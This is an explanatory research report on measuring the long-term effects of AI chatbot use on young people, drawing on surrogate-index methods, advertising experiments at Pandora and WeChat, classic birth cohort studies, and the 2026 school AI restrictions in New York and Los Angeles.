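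An experiment at the music service Pandora shows how badly observational data can mislead. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of adverts that almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. The effect on listening grew for 12 to 15 months and was eventually about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. The team then tried to reproduce the final result from observational data alone, by comparing 18 million listeners who had all received Pandora's normal service.

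| Method | Effect of one more advert per hour on listening time |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier use | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand in different cities and age groups | −11.5% |

Adjusting for more differences between listeners made the estimate worse, although researchers usually expect such adjustments to help. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same advert. People who listen for many hours use up the adverts available to them, so long listening lowers the rate of adverts, and a low rate of adverts also makes people listen longer.

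The observational methods suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more adverts led more people to pay for the version without them.

The Pandora results do not measure how often a surrogate index fails, because none of these comparisons used one. But the weights in an index usually come from the same kind of data, and Pandora's analysts could not have recognised the errors without the experiment. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) proposes a remedy that uses several early measures, taken in sequence, to correct for hidden factors that affect both the early and late results. The correction depends on an assumption about how each measure influences the next.

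In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of adverts on listening took over a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. An evaluator therefore can't assume that all early measures will settle at the same time.

### Cohorts that grew up without AI

Researchers could use existing birth cohort studies to estimate how measures in adolescence predict outcomes in adulthood. But the adults in those studies grew up without chatbots, so it is doubtful that the same relationships hold for adolescents today. A teenager who stopped seeing friends in 1990 was probably alone more, while one who does so now may spend the time talking to an AI companion. Scores on tests taken without AI may matter less for a person's career if AI can do the work, or more if few people can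 still check that work.

An evaluator can check how much the forecast depends on the old weights. The forecast would be −0.03 SD if both weights were half as large today, and −0.12 SD if both were twice as large. It stays negative unless a weight changes sign, so the old data may predict the direction of the effect better than its size. This holds only if the surrogacy assumption does, because a benefit that neither measure captured could outweigh the harm.

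The new experiment must also measure the same things as the old study. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) explains how to design a short experiment around existing records. In one example, school records contain class size, a routine test score and whether each pupil graduated. Schools may put pupils who need help into small classes, and the routine score is too coarse to correct for this. Kawato advises the experimenter to give the same routine test, score it in the same way and add a longer assessment of ability. The routine test links the experiment to the records, and the longer assessment supplies detail that the records lack. The longer assessment should not divide pupils into more levels than the routine score can separate.

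Kawato's full method needs records in which some people received the treatment, so it will not work with cohorts that predate chatbots. It could become useful once school or health records include AI use. The advice about shared measures already applies. If a cohort study asked 16-year-olds how many evenings a week they went out with friends, a chatbot trial should ask it too, even if its investigators prefer a newer scale.

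### When the exposure continues

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that earlier surrogate methods deal with the long-term effect of a short treatment. A job-training course, for example, ends, and its later effects come from what people gained or lost while they were on it. A companion chatbot, by contrast, keeps affecting its users for as long as they use it.

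Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that the index gives an incomplete forecast when people keep using a new product after the early measures are taken. Nobody in the older data had the product, so the index forecasts what would happen if everyone stopped using it on the day investigators took those measures. It leaves out any further change that continued use causes in the measures or in how they affect the outcome.

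A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose each month with the companion lowers a teenager's social contact by 0.04 SD, while a fifth of any existing gap closes by itself:

gap next month = 0.8 × gap this month − 0.04

After three months, the gap is −0.10 SD. By the end of the year, it would shrink to −0.01 if the teenagers then stopped using the companion, or grow to −0.19 if they continued. An index built from the records of teenagers without companions would forecast −0.01, because those teenagers had no companion continuing to reduce their contact.

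Methods for long-term treatments estimate both numbers, the 0.8 and the 0.04, from the experiment itself, so they don't need an older study. They then apply those numbers month after month. Tran and colleagues do this with techniques from offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the results of one course of action from data recorded under another. In their simulation of a video-streaming service, two periods of data were enough to estimate the effect of a permanent change correctly. A surrogate index using the same data gave the same estimate however long the treatment lasted.

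This approach also makes demanding assumptions, including that the measures capture everything about a person's present state that affects what happens next. When Tran and colleagues hid an important part of that state from their method, it seriously underestimated the effect. The same error could occur if an AI companion gradually made teenagers less confident with strangers, but this affected their friendships only later.

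The process must also stay the same after the experiment ends. If the companion's novelty wore off after three months and its monthly effect fell from 0.04 to 0.01 SD, the gap after a year would be −0.06 instead of the forecast −0.19. Tran and colleagues also estimate an average over all future periods that gives earlier ones more weight, which suits a subscription business better than a harm that first appears at age 30.

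Huang and colleagues tested a similar method in two experiments on the search function of WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with more than a million users. In one, they used data from the first two weeks to forecast the effect on how often people searched in week seven, and the forecast was about 5% too high. Across both experiments, the average bias was 59.8% lower than with simpler methods. But when they used three or four weeks of data in the seven-week experiment, their forecasts had a larger mean squared error (which counts random error as well as bias) than forecasts that assumed the early effect would stay constant.

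The longer of these experiments lasted 20 weeks, and errors multiply over longer periods. If 15% of the gap in the companion model closes each month instead of 20%, the gap at three months is still −0.10 SD to two decimal places, so the two rates could hardly be distinguished in a short trial. But the eventual gap is −0.27 SD instead of −0.20 SD.

### Why narrow intervals can mislead

A surrogate index often looks more certain than a direct measurement of the late outcome. Suppose the companion trial has 5,000 teenagers in each group. If the investigators waited until everyone was 30, they would know the effect to within about 0.04 SD, with 95% confidence. The index would give a 95% interval of only about 0.013 SD either way, assuming the older study was large enough to estimate the weights precisely.

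The interval is narrow because predicted well-being varies much less than actual well-being. If contact and test scores are uncorrelated, weights of 0.30 and 0.15 mean that together they explain about 11% of the variation in adult well-being. If the assumptions hold, the companion has no effect on the other 89%, so leaving it out of the index makes the estimate more precise. But early measures that explained even less would make the interval narrower still. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* warned that such intervals do not account for any remaining confounding.

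The job-training data show how much of an estimate's certainty can come from its assumptions alone. The index's 95% interval after six quarters was roughly 4.9 to 7.3 points. When Athey and colleagues dropped only the surrogacy assumption, the effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability but kept surrogacy, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

Ranges that wide are little help for making decisions. Athey and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the evaluator states the largest direct effect that seems plausible and widens the forecast to allow for it. If the companion could do up to 0.05 SD of good or harm that neither early measure captures, the forecast of −0.06 becomes a range of about −0.11 to −0.01, before accounting for sampling error. Recruiting more teenagers would not narrow that range, but a better understanding of how the companion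 affects them might.

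## What have birth cohort studies detected about early exposures?

The older data behind a surrogate index would often come from a birth cohort study. These studies can also reveal late harms directly. Researchers enrol people at or before birth, record their exposures, and check on them every few years.

Birth cohort studies record the exposure before anyone knows the outcome. If researchers asked mothers afterwards, a woman whose daughter had just developed cancer might search her memory of the pregnancy much harder than a woman whose daughter was well, which could produce a false association. Cohort studies avoid this problem but remain open to confounding. People also drop out over the decades, and those in poor health may be the most likely to leave. The most convincing results have come from places where an accident of history or geography exposed rich and poor families alike.

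### Famine before birth

In September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allied advance. The German occupiers responded by banning food transport to the west of the country. They later allowed shipments by water, but the canals froze. Official rations in cities such as Amsterdam fell below 1,000 calories a day in November, then varied between 400 and 800 until around the liberation in May 1945. By June they were above 2,000.

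Fifty years later, researchers used the birth records of an Amsterdam hospital to assemble a cohort of 2,414 people born around the time of the famine. *Cohort profile* (Bleker, de Rooij and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Because the authorities had recorded rations every week, the researchers could use a person's date of birth to work out how much food the mother had been entitled to at each stage of pregnancy. They counted people as exposed if the mother's ration averaged less than 1,000 calories over any 13 weeks, and compared them with people born at the same hospital before the famine or conceived after it.

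| Stage of pregnancy during the famine | Birth weight compared with unexposed babies | Coronary heart disease at about age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 257 g lighter | 2.5% |
| Middle | 165 g lighter | 0.9% |
| Early | 79 g heavier | 8.8% |
| Not exposed | | 3.8% (born before), 2.6% (conceived after) |

An evaluator in 1945 who used birth weight as a surrogate for later health would have missed a group at high risk of heart disease. People whose mothers went hungry early in pregnancy were slightly heavier than normal at birth, yet they had about three times the usual rate of heart disease at 50. Bleker and colleagues suggest that hunger did the most damage while the organs were forming, and that adaptations that let a fetus keep growing can still harm its health decades later.

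In another early check in the 1970s, researchers found no effect of the famine on the IQ scores of 19-year-old military conscripts. The same records showed more obesity among men exposed early in pregnancy, so whether the check was reassuring depended on which outcome the researchers examined.

The heart disease figures come from 736 people, of whom only about 24 had the disease. The team has compared the groups on more than thirty measures, so a few differences of this size would turn up by chance. But a separate Dutch study had very similar findings when it compared exposed people with their unexposed siblings, which removes many differences between families. Studies of famines in Nigeria, China, Austria and Ukraine also found more diabetes among people exposed before birth.

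Even such a clean exposure leaves some problems. Fertility fell by about half during the famine, so the women who conceived may have been unusually healthy. About 26% of the mothers in the early-pregnancy group had never married, compared with 13% to 16% in the unexposed groups. Researchers cannot separate the effects of hunger from those of the stress, infections and strange foods (including tulip bulbs) that came with it. In 2018, only 595 of the 1,207 people the researchers could still invite agreed to take part. If the sickest exposed people had died or declined, the study would underestimate the harm.

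The harm was still emerging late in life. By their early sixties, women exposed to famine in early gestation had died at nearly twice the rate of unexposed women. The same was not true of men. A later follow-up, *Women exposed to famine in early gestation have increased mortality*, extends the finding for women to age 76.

### Childhood lead and adult IQ

Lead is harder to study than famine because in most countries poor children are exposed to more of it. If they later do badly in tests, poverty could be the reason. The Dunedin study in New Zealand, which has followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973, largely avoided this problem. Most of the lead in the city's air came from car exhausts, and children from every social class breathed it. The correlation between a child's lead level and the family's social position was 0.03, almost zero.

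Reuben, Caspi and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status*, compared blood lead levels at age 11 with IQ at age 38 in the 565 surviving cohort members who had a lead measurement. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with an adult IQ 1.61 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.48), after adjustment for the person's childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and the family's social position. People with higher childhood lead levels also ended up in slightly lower-status jobs than their parents.

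A loss of 1.61 IQ points is about 0.11 SD, close in size to the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. No doctor would notice a loss that small in a single patient. The cohort study could detect it partly because about 94% of surviving members took the IQ test at age 38.

Blood lead at age 11 had almost no correlation with IQ at 7 and 9 (−0.03) but a small one with IQ at 38 (−0.11). IQ tests in primary school would therefore have suggested that lead was harmless in these children. The damage may have shown only as they grew up, or a single blood test at 11 may be a poor measure of how much lead a child had absorbed by 7. Reuben and colleagues had no other lead measurements from childhood, so they could not tell whether children were more sensitive to lead at some ages than at others. They also stress that an observational study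 cannot establish cause.

The result came too late to inform the most important decision, which was to remove lead from petrol. New Zealand had finished doing so in 1996, 21 years before the paper appeared, based on other evidence. The paper did add a reason to keep helping people after their exposure had ended. Reuben and colleagues argue that a short-lived response to an event such as the water contamination in Flint, Michigan, may not be enough.

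### DDT in stored blood

For years, most studies found no link between the insecticide DDT and breast cancer. *The Pine River Statement*, a review of DDT's effects on health, identifies two weaknesses in these studies. Most measured women's blood long after exposure, so they had to use a related chemical, DDE, as a stand-in for DDT. And most of the women had not been exposed to DDT when they were young, which is probably when breast tissue is most vulnerable.

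The Child Health and Development Studies could avoid both problems because their founders had collected and stored blood samples half a century earlier. Between 1959 and 1967, when DDT use was at its height, they enrolled pregnant women around Oakland, California, who belonged to the same health plan. *Prenatal Exposure to the Pesticide DDT and Hypertension Diagnosed in Women* reports that staff took blood in each trimester and again shortly after delivery. According to the Endocrine Society's *Fifty year-long study first to directly connect breast cancer risk*, the project covered 20,754 pregnancies, from which 9,300 daughters were born.

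By 2012, researchers had traced 118 daughters who had developed breast cancer by the age of 52. They tested blood samples from the mothers of those women and of 354 others born in the same years who did not have cancer. This design, called a nested case-control study, meant they did not have to test all 9,300 samples. *DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* (2015) reports that daughters whose mothers were in the top quarter for one form of DDT had 3.7 times the odds of breast cancer of daughters whose mothers were in the bottom quarter. The mother's age, race, weight and history of breast cancer did not explain the difference.

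The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 9.0, so the true effect could be modest or very large, and the paper calls for experiments to confirm it. The finding has some bearing on current policy because parts of Africa and Asia still use DDT. In the United States, which banned most uses in 1972, the finding's main practical value was to identify women who might need closer screening.

Because the cohort's founders kept blood samples, later researchers could choose which chemicals to study, and nobody had to predict in 1959 which ones would matter. The nearest equivalent for AI use is a record of what people and the system wrote to each other. Asking adults in 2050 how they used chatbots as children would reveal little about that use, just as measuring DDT in middle age reveals little about early exposure.

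### DES and a cancer almost nobody had seen

Between the 1940s and 1971, doctors gave millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, but it didn't work. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, 2011) lists four controlled trials from the 1950s that found no benefit, the largest with more than 1,600 women. A 1957 advertisement in a medical journal still recommended DES for "ALL pregnancies".

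The harm came to light by a different route, when doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina in the late 1960s. Until 1966, the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people".

Herbst and two colleagues ran a case-control study, which starts from the outcome and works back to earlier exposures. For each of eight young patients, they found four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all 40 mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking and X-rays, as Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* explains. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, while none of the other 32 had. The FDA acted against its use in pregnancy the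 same year.

Eight patients were enough to reveal the link because it was so strong and the cancer so rare. An ordinary birth cohort would almost certainly have missed it. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for exposed daughters. If 3% of a cohort of 10,000 girls had been exposed, researchers would have expected 0.3 cases, and a single case would have looked like chance.

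Researchers later built cohorts around known DES exposure and found effects that the case-control study could not. Hoover's team combined several of these cohorts, which together had more than 5,000 eligible exposed daughters.

| Outcome | Rate compared with unexposed daughters | Cumulative risk if exposed | Cumulative risk if unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cell adenocarcinoma | 39 times | 0.1% | 0.0% |
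| Abnormal cervical cells that may turn cancerous | 2.3 times | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer from age 40 | 1.8 times | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Exposed daughters were also 2.4 times as likely to be infertile and 4.7 times as likely to give birth prematurely, so the cancer that revealed the drug's harm was a small part of the damage. Infertility and premature birth are common enough that a few more cases would not surprise a doctor, and without the eight cancer patients, researchers might never have looked for an increase.

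Confounding was a concern because doctors tended to prescribe DES to women who had bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, and their daughters might have had more problems even without the drug. One of the combined cohorts helps address this because it consists of daughters of women in the largest of the 1950s trials, where the investigators, rather than the patient's own doctor, decided who got the drug. In that group, exposure multiplied the rate of any of the twelve outcomes by 2.2, compared with 2.1 across all the cohorts. This result came decades after the trial ended and was possible only because the participants and their children could still be found.

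Even the specialised cohorts contain few cases of the rare cancer. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, cite a follow-up of 4,822 exposed women in which four developed it, when 0.15 cases would be normal. They used cancer registries covering over 90% of the US population to compare women born in the DES years with women born earlier. At ages 45 to 49, women born in the DES years had 3.2 times the expected number of cases. Registries can provide enough cases to study, but White and colleagues did not know which women had been exposed, and most had not, so the method may greatly understate the risk from exposure.

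### Mercury in the Faroe Islands and the Seychelles

Two good cohort studies can also reach different conclusions. Mass poisonings with methylmercury, which builds up in fish and whales, caused severe brain damage in babies in Japan and Iraq. In the late 1980s, researchers set up cohorts in two island populations to find out whether the much smaller amounts in seafood were also harmful.

| | Faroe Islands | Seychelles |
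|---|---|---|
| Main source of mercury | Pilot whale meat | Ocean fish, about 12 meals a week |
| Children enrolled | 1,022 | 779 |
| Children tested | 917 at age 7 | 643 at age 9 |
| Result | Worse attention, language and memory with more mercury | No consistent effect |

*Cognitive deficit in 7-year-old children with prenatal exposure to methylmercury* (1997) first reported deficits in Faroese children, and *Cohort studies of Faroese children concerning potential adverse health effects* (Weihe and Grandjean, 2012) reports that the deficits were present again at 14. In the Seychelles, *Prenatal methylmercury exposure from ocean fish consumption in the Seychelles child development study* (Myers, Davidson and colleagues, 2003) examined 21 outcomes and found an association with mercury for two. Boys with more exposure were slower at fitting pegs into a board with their weaker hand, and teachers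 rated children with more exposure as less hyperactive. With 21 tests, about one such association would appear by chance.

*Relation of Prenatal Methylmercury Exposure from Environmental Sources to Childhood IQ* (Jacobson, Muckle and colleagues, 2015) reports that two expert panels, one convened by the White House, could not explain the conflicting results of two well-designed cohort studies with similar exposure.

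The Faroese study found a statistically significant effect and the Seychelles study did not, but both results could reflect the same small harm from mercury. The National Academy of Sciences panel calculated that a Faroese child with 1 SD more mercury typically scored 0.075 SD lower on a test. The Seychelles results for IQ, converted to the same units, give a fall of 0.05 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.03. That interval contains the Faroese figure. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tests and different measures of mercury.

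Scientists have also proposed two substantive explanations. One is that whale blubber contains PCBs, industrial chemicals that may also affect the brain and are almost absent from the Seychelles. The other is that fish contains nutrients that help the brain develop. A mother who eats more fish gives her child more of both mercury and these nutrients, so the nutrients can hide the harm the mercury does.

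Jacobson and colleagues tested both ideas in 282 Inuit children in Arctic Quebec, using umbilical cord blood. Adjusting for PCBs did not change the link between mercury and lower IQ, but adjusting for DHA, a fatty acid in fish, made it significantly stronger. This supports the nutrient explanation, though in a second Seychelles cohort, adjusting for DHA strengthened the link between mercury and infants' movement skills but did not change the findings for tests at age five.

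In August 1998, without waiting for agreement, officials in the Faroes advised women to eat less whale meat and blubber. The typical level of mercury in cord blood fell from about 23 micrograms per litre among the children tested in the first cohort to 4.4 among babies born between 2007 and 2009.

Like fish, AI systems may well bring benefits and harms together, which makes their effects hard to measure. A child who uses a chatbot for several hours a week may get good explanations of homework but less practice at working alone. A cohort study that recorded only hours of use might find no effect on school results even if the chatbot was doing both good and harm, and it would not show how to keep the benefit while avoiding the harm.

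### Breastfeeding and family background

Breastfed children score higher on intelligence tests, by about 3.5 points on average across 14 observational studies. But in rich countries, better-off and better-educated mothers breastfeed more, and their children would probably do well anyway. Adjusting for family circumstances removed about half of the association in the UK Millennium Cohort (*To what extent does confounding explain the association between breastfeeding duration*). Any such adjustment may miss some confounding, and it is unclear how much.

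Comparing countries gave researchers a cleverer way to test whether family background explains these associations. *Infant Feeding and School Attainment in Five Cohorts* describes an earlier analysis that compared a British cohort, ALSPAC, with one from Pelotas in Brazil. Breastfeeding was much more common in better-off families in the British cohort, but hardly related to social position in Pelotas. An association produced by family background should therefore appear in the British cohort and not in Pelotas. The links between breastfeeding and lower body weight and blood pressure roughly followed this pattern, but the link with IQ appeared in both cohorts.

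*Association between breastfeeding and intelligence, educational attainment, and income at 30 years* extends the IQ finding to adults in a different Pelotas cohort. At age 30, people who had been breastfed for at least a year scored nearly 4 IQ points higher than those breastfed for less than a month, and they had spent longer in education and earned more.

The strongest evidence comes from a trial in Belarus called PROBIT. Randomly assigning babies to formula would be unethical, so the investigators randomly assigned 31 hospitals and their clinics either to promote breastfeeding or to continue as usual, and followed about 17,000 babies. Mothers in the promotion group breastfed for longer. At six and a half, their children scored 7.5 points higher on verbal IQ and 5.9 points higher on overall IQ (95% confidence interval for overall IQ, −1.0 to 12.8). The investigators found no reduction in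 obesity, which matches the comparison between Britain and Brazil.

Even so, the size of the IQ effect is doubtful. The paediatricians who gave the tests knew which group their hospital was in and may have scored generously. When the investigators retested the children by computer at 16, the verbal advantage had fallen to 1.4 points. The early result may have been inflated, or the benefit may have faded as school and friends came to matter more.

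One of the associations found in observational studies was probably causal, while others mostly reflected family background. More data from Britain alone could not have shown which was which. Research on chatbots faces the same problem, except that the confounder is loneliness rather than social class. It would help to study a country or age group in which lonely people are no more likely than others to use chatbots. Developers could also run encouragement trials, in which they randomly prompt some users to take breaks and, years later, compare everyone who was prompted with everyone who wasn't, regardless of who took breaks.

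### The National Children's Study

The United States tried to build a cohort big enough to study both rare outcomes and small effects. Congress authorised the National Children's Study in 2000. It was to enrol 100,000 children before birth and follow them to age 21, collecting samples including their blood and the air in their homes.

The main phase of the US National Children's Study never began. In a pilot that started in 2009, staff went door to door in selected counties looking for women who were pregnant or might soon be, which proved slow and expensive. The organisers tried other ways of recruiting and redesigned the study more than once. In December 2014, the National Institutes of Health closed the study after expert reviewers concluded that it was not feasible as designed. It had cost more than $1 billion, and the pilot had enrolled about 5,000 children.

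The study was meant to serve researchers of asthma, autism, obesity, injuries and chemical exposure, and each group had measurements to add. Many successful cohorts were much smaller in scope. The Dunedin study followed one city's births from a single year, and the Dutch researchers used one hospital's files. Because of their limited size, neither could have detected a cancer with a risk of 1 in 1,000.

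A slow start would harm a study of AI even more than a study of lead or DDT, because AI systems would change while researchers organised themselves, whereas those chemicals stayed the same. The National Children's Study closed fourteen years after it was authorised, which is more than three times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

### Television and other screens

Television is the closest thing to AI use that a birth cohort study has followed from childhood into adult life. The Dunedin researchers asked about viewing several times between the ages of 5 and 15. In 2004, Hancox, Milne and Poulton reported that people who had watched more were heavier, less fit and more likely to smoke at 26. They calculated that, if television caused these differences, watching more than two hours a day accounted for 17% of the cohort's cases of excess weight and the same share of its smoking.

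In later papers from the same cohort, each extra hour of television on a weeknight was associated with a 43% higher risk of leaving school without qualifications and a 25% lower chance of a university degree, after adjustment for IQ and sex. It was also associated with about a 30% higher risk of criminal conviction.

These effects are much larger than lead's effect on IQ, but the evidence for them is less convincing. Children were exposed to lead regardless of what their parents did, whereas parents influence how much television a child watches, and households that leave the set on all evening probably differ in other ways. The researchers adjusted for social position and early behaviour problems, and in the crime study also for parental control. The associations persisted, but as with breastfeeding, nobody can be sure the adjustments were enough.

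Evidence from a setting where families had less choice about television points the other way. Television reached different American cities in different years during the 1940s and 1950s, mostly for reasons unrelated to any one family. In 2008, Gentzkow and Shapiro used those dates to compare children who grew up with and without television. An extra year of television before school was associated with test scores about 0.02 standard deviations higher in adolescence, which is close to no effect. Their study does not refute the Dunedin results, because it covered younger children, different programmes and a different outcome, but it makes it less likely that television itself does great harm to learning.

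Newer cohorts have followed children with more kinds of screen, over shorter periods:

- **Canada, 2019:** Madigan and colleagues followed 2,441 children. Those with 1 SD more screen time at age two scored 0.08 SD lower on a developmental questionnaire at three. Slower development did not predict more screen time later, which is some evidence against the idea that parents hand screens to children who are already struggling.
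- **Japan, 2023:** Takahashi and colleagues studied 7,097 children. Those who spent four or more hours a day with screens at age one had 4.8 times the odds of delayed communication at two, compared with those who spent less than one hour. By age four, the ratio was 2.7. Mothers of the heaviest users were younger and had lower incomes and more postnatal depression, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured.

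The dispute about teenagers and screens is partly about how strongly screen use is associated with well-being. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed three large surveys, including the Millennium Cohort, and calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined television and games with social media, and boys with girls, and that the association was considerably larger for girls who used social media heavily. Because both sides relied on associations, agreeing on their size would not have settled whether screen use made teenagers unhappy or unhappiness led them to use screens more.

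New Zealand had only two television channels for most of the Dunedin members' childhood, so an hour of viewing was a fairly similar experience for all of them. Yet researchers still disagree about how that viewing affected them. An hour with a chatbot varies more, since it can be a geometry lesson or a conversation with an invented girlfriend.

### What made detection possible

DES greatly increased the risk of a disease that hardly existed in young people, so doctors noticed the effect without a cohort study. Lead had a small effect on a trait everyone has, and researchers could detect it only because exposure had little to do with family background and nearly all the participants stayed in the study. The suspected harms of AI look more like those of lead, but people choose their own exposure to AI, as they do with television.

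| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI use have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharply dated exposure | The Dutch famine began and ended within months, so a birth date showed who was exposed and when | Partly. The launch dates of products are known, but people start at different times and the exposure does not end |
| Stored samples | Blood from the 1960s let researchers measure DDT half a century later | Possibly. Conversation logs could serve, if companies keep them and users agree to share them |
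| Large effect | DES raised the rate of one cancer 39 times | Not so far. Trials lasting weeks have mostly found small effects, and nobody has measured the late ones |
| Rare outcome | Eight cases of an almost unknown cancer were enough to reveal DES | Mostly no. Loneliness, depression and weak skills are common, though an unusual psychiatric illness might stand out |
| Exposure unrelated to family circumstances | Car exhausts in Dunedin affected children of every social class | No. People choose whether and how to use AI, though a staggered launch or a school ban could create a fair comparison |

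## How would one follow AI users for years?

Anyone who wants to know in 2050 how chatbots affected today's children will depend on records that somebody else kept, as did the researchers who linked DDT to breast cancer. Investigators who start a long study today have to decide which late outcomes to measure, what ages to enroll, how to record exposure, whom to use as a comparison group and how often to take measurements.

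### Outcomes, ages and exposure

Investigators should name a few late outcomes in advance, such as persistent loneliness, performance on tests taken without AI, and treatment for mental illness. Ideally, some would come from records that schools and hospitals already keep, so investigators can still follow people who stop answering questionnaires. If they also reuse questions from older cohort studies, they can use the answers in a surrogate index.

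The best age to enrol children is probably about eight. Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots* summarises a study in which 9.4% of eight- and nine-year-olds used AI chatbots on their phones. The figure was 20.5% at ages 10 to 12, 42% at 13 and 14, and 50.4% at 15 to 17. Investigators could therefore measure most eight-year-olds before they started using chatbots, and would have roughly equal numbers of users and non-users by the time the children were 15. The figures leave out laptops, so true use is probably higher. A study of lost skills would also need adults, because children have not yet learned many of those skills.

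Most children in that study averaged a few minutes of chatbot use a day or less, but some averaged more than 40 minutes. A cohort that enrolled children at random would contain few heavy users, so researchers studying heavy use would have to recruit them specifically.

Researchers also need to know what people use AI for. Digital Wellness Lab's *Pulse AI Chatbots Survey Questions* (2026), a questionnaire for 13- to 17-year-olds, has separate questions about learning, creativity and advice. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) describes a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and 42.8% of those did so at least monthly. In a cohort of 10,000 people that age, about 820 would ask for such advice at least monthly. If only those 820 were at risk, comparing all AI users with all non-users would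 probably miss the harm.

An ideal record would include the date and length of every session, its purpose, the product and model version, and whether the system remembered earlier conversations. Dates matter because children may be more sensitive at some ages, and because a habit that is getting worse may differ from a stable one. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) tracked how addictive use of phones, social media and games changed in the same children over several years, because earlier research had mostly measured total screen time.

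### Finding a fair comparison

People choose whether to use AI, so finding a comparison group is the hardest part of the design. Researchers can look for one in four main places.

| Source of comparison | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdout group | A developer withholds a feature, such as memory, from a random set of users for years | Users can get the feature from another company |
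| Randomised abstention | Investigators pay or prompt a random half of users to stop | Few people will stop for years |
| Timing between places | One district or country restricts AI before another | Other things change in the same place |
| Siblings | Investigators compare a child who uses AI heavily with a brother or sister who does not | The two children may differ in ways that led one of them to AI |

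A long holdout would be the most convincing of these, but only developers can run one. They would not want to keep an old model running for five years, so they would have to withhold the same feature from the holdout group in each new model. The result would show the effect of that feature, not of AI use as a whole. If half the holdout group got the feature elsewhere, the difference between the groups would halve, and detecting it would take about four times as many people.

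Independent researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to stop using AI assistants, but this is expensive. Zhao and colleagues offered an $80 bonus for going two weeks without them. At that rate, a year would cost about $2,100 per person, or $17 million for 8,150 people, and many would surely want more. Prompting people to take breaks is much cheaper, but most will ignore the prompts.

Comparing siblings removes much of the influence of family income and parenting, but it doesn't rule out that one child turned to the chatbot because they were already lonelier. A younger sibling also meets AI at an earlier age and in a more capable form, so the effects of birth order are hard to separate from those of exposure. Because siblings' habits are often similar, errors in the exposure record can easily be larger than the real difference in their exposure.

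### The school limits of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI for the school year. New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles blocked AI tools on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026).

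Unlike surveys of users, these limits let investigators study a change in access that didn't depend on whether a pupil was lonely or struggling. A sixth-grader in Queens lost access at school because of where she lives. Investigators could take the change in New York pupils' test scores and subtract the change in similar districts without limits, a method called *difference in differences*. If scores rose by 3 points in New York and 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 2 points. The method assumes that without the limits, New York's scores would have changed by the same amount as scores in the other districts.

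The most obvious problem with the comparison is that pupils also use AI at home. Dale notes that Los Angeles cannot stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a district profile. Suppose a pupil uses AI for five hours a week, one of them at school. The limits then remove at most a fifth of the exposure, and less if the pupil makes up the hour at home. If harm is proportional to hours, the effect is also at most a fifth of what stopping all use would produce, and investigators need at least 25 times as many pupils to detect it. Few children use companion chatbots in class, so investigators can learn very little about their effects from the school limits.

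AI will also remain in many classrooms. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) gives the examples of the design tool Canva, translation apps and Google Search, which summarises results with AI by default. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name them. City officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so nobody can say how much the moratorium reduced it. Los Angeles may be better placed, because its web filter can record the use of each app to the second. If the district has kept such records from before September, investigators could measure the change directly.

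The AI ban probably changed little for Los Angeles pupils under 13, because the district had already limited approved AI tools to pupils who were at least 13 and had completed a course on digital citizenship (K-12 Dive). Investigators can therefore compare age groups. If results change as much among ten-year-olds as among fifteen-year-olds, the ban is probably not the reason.

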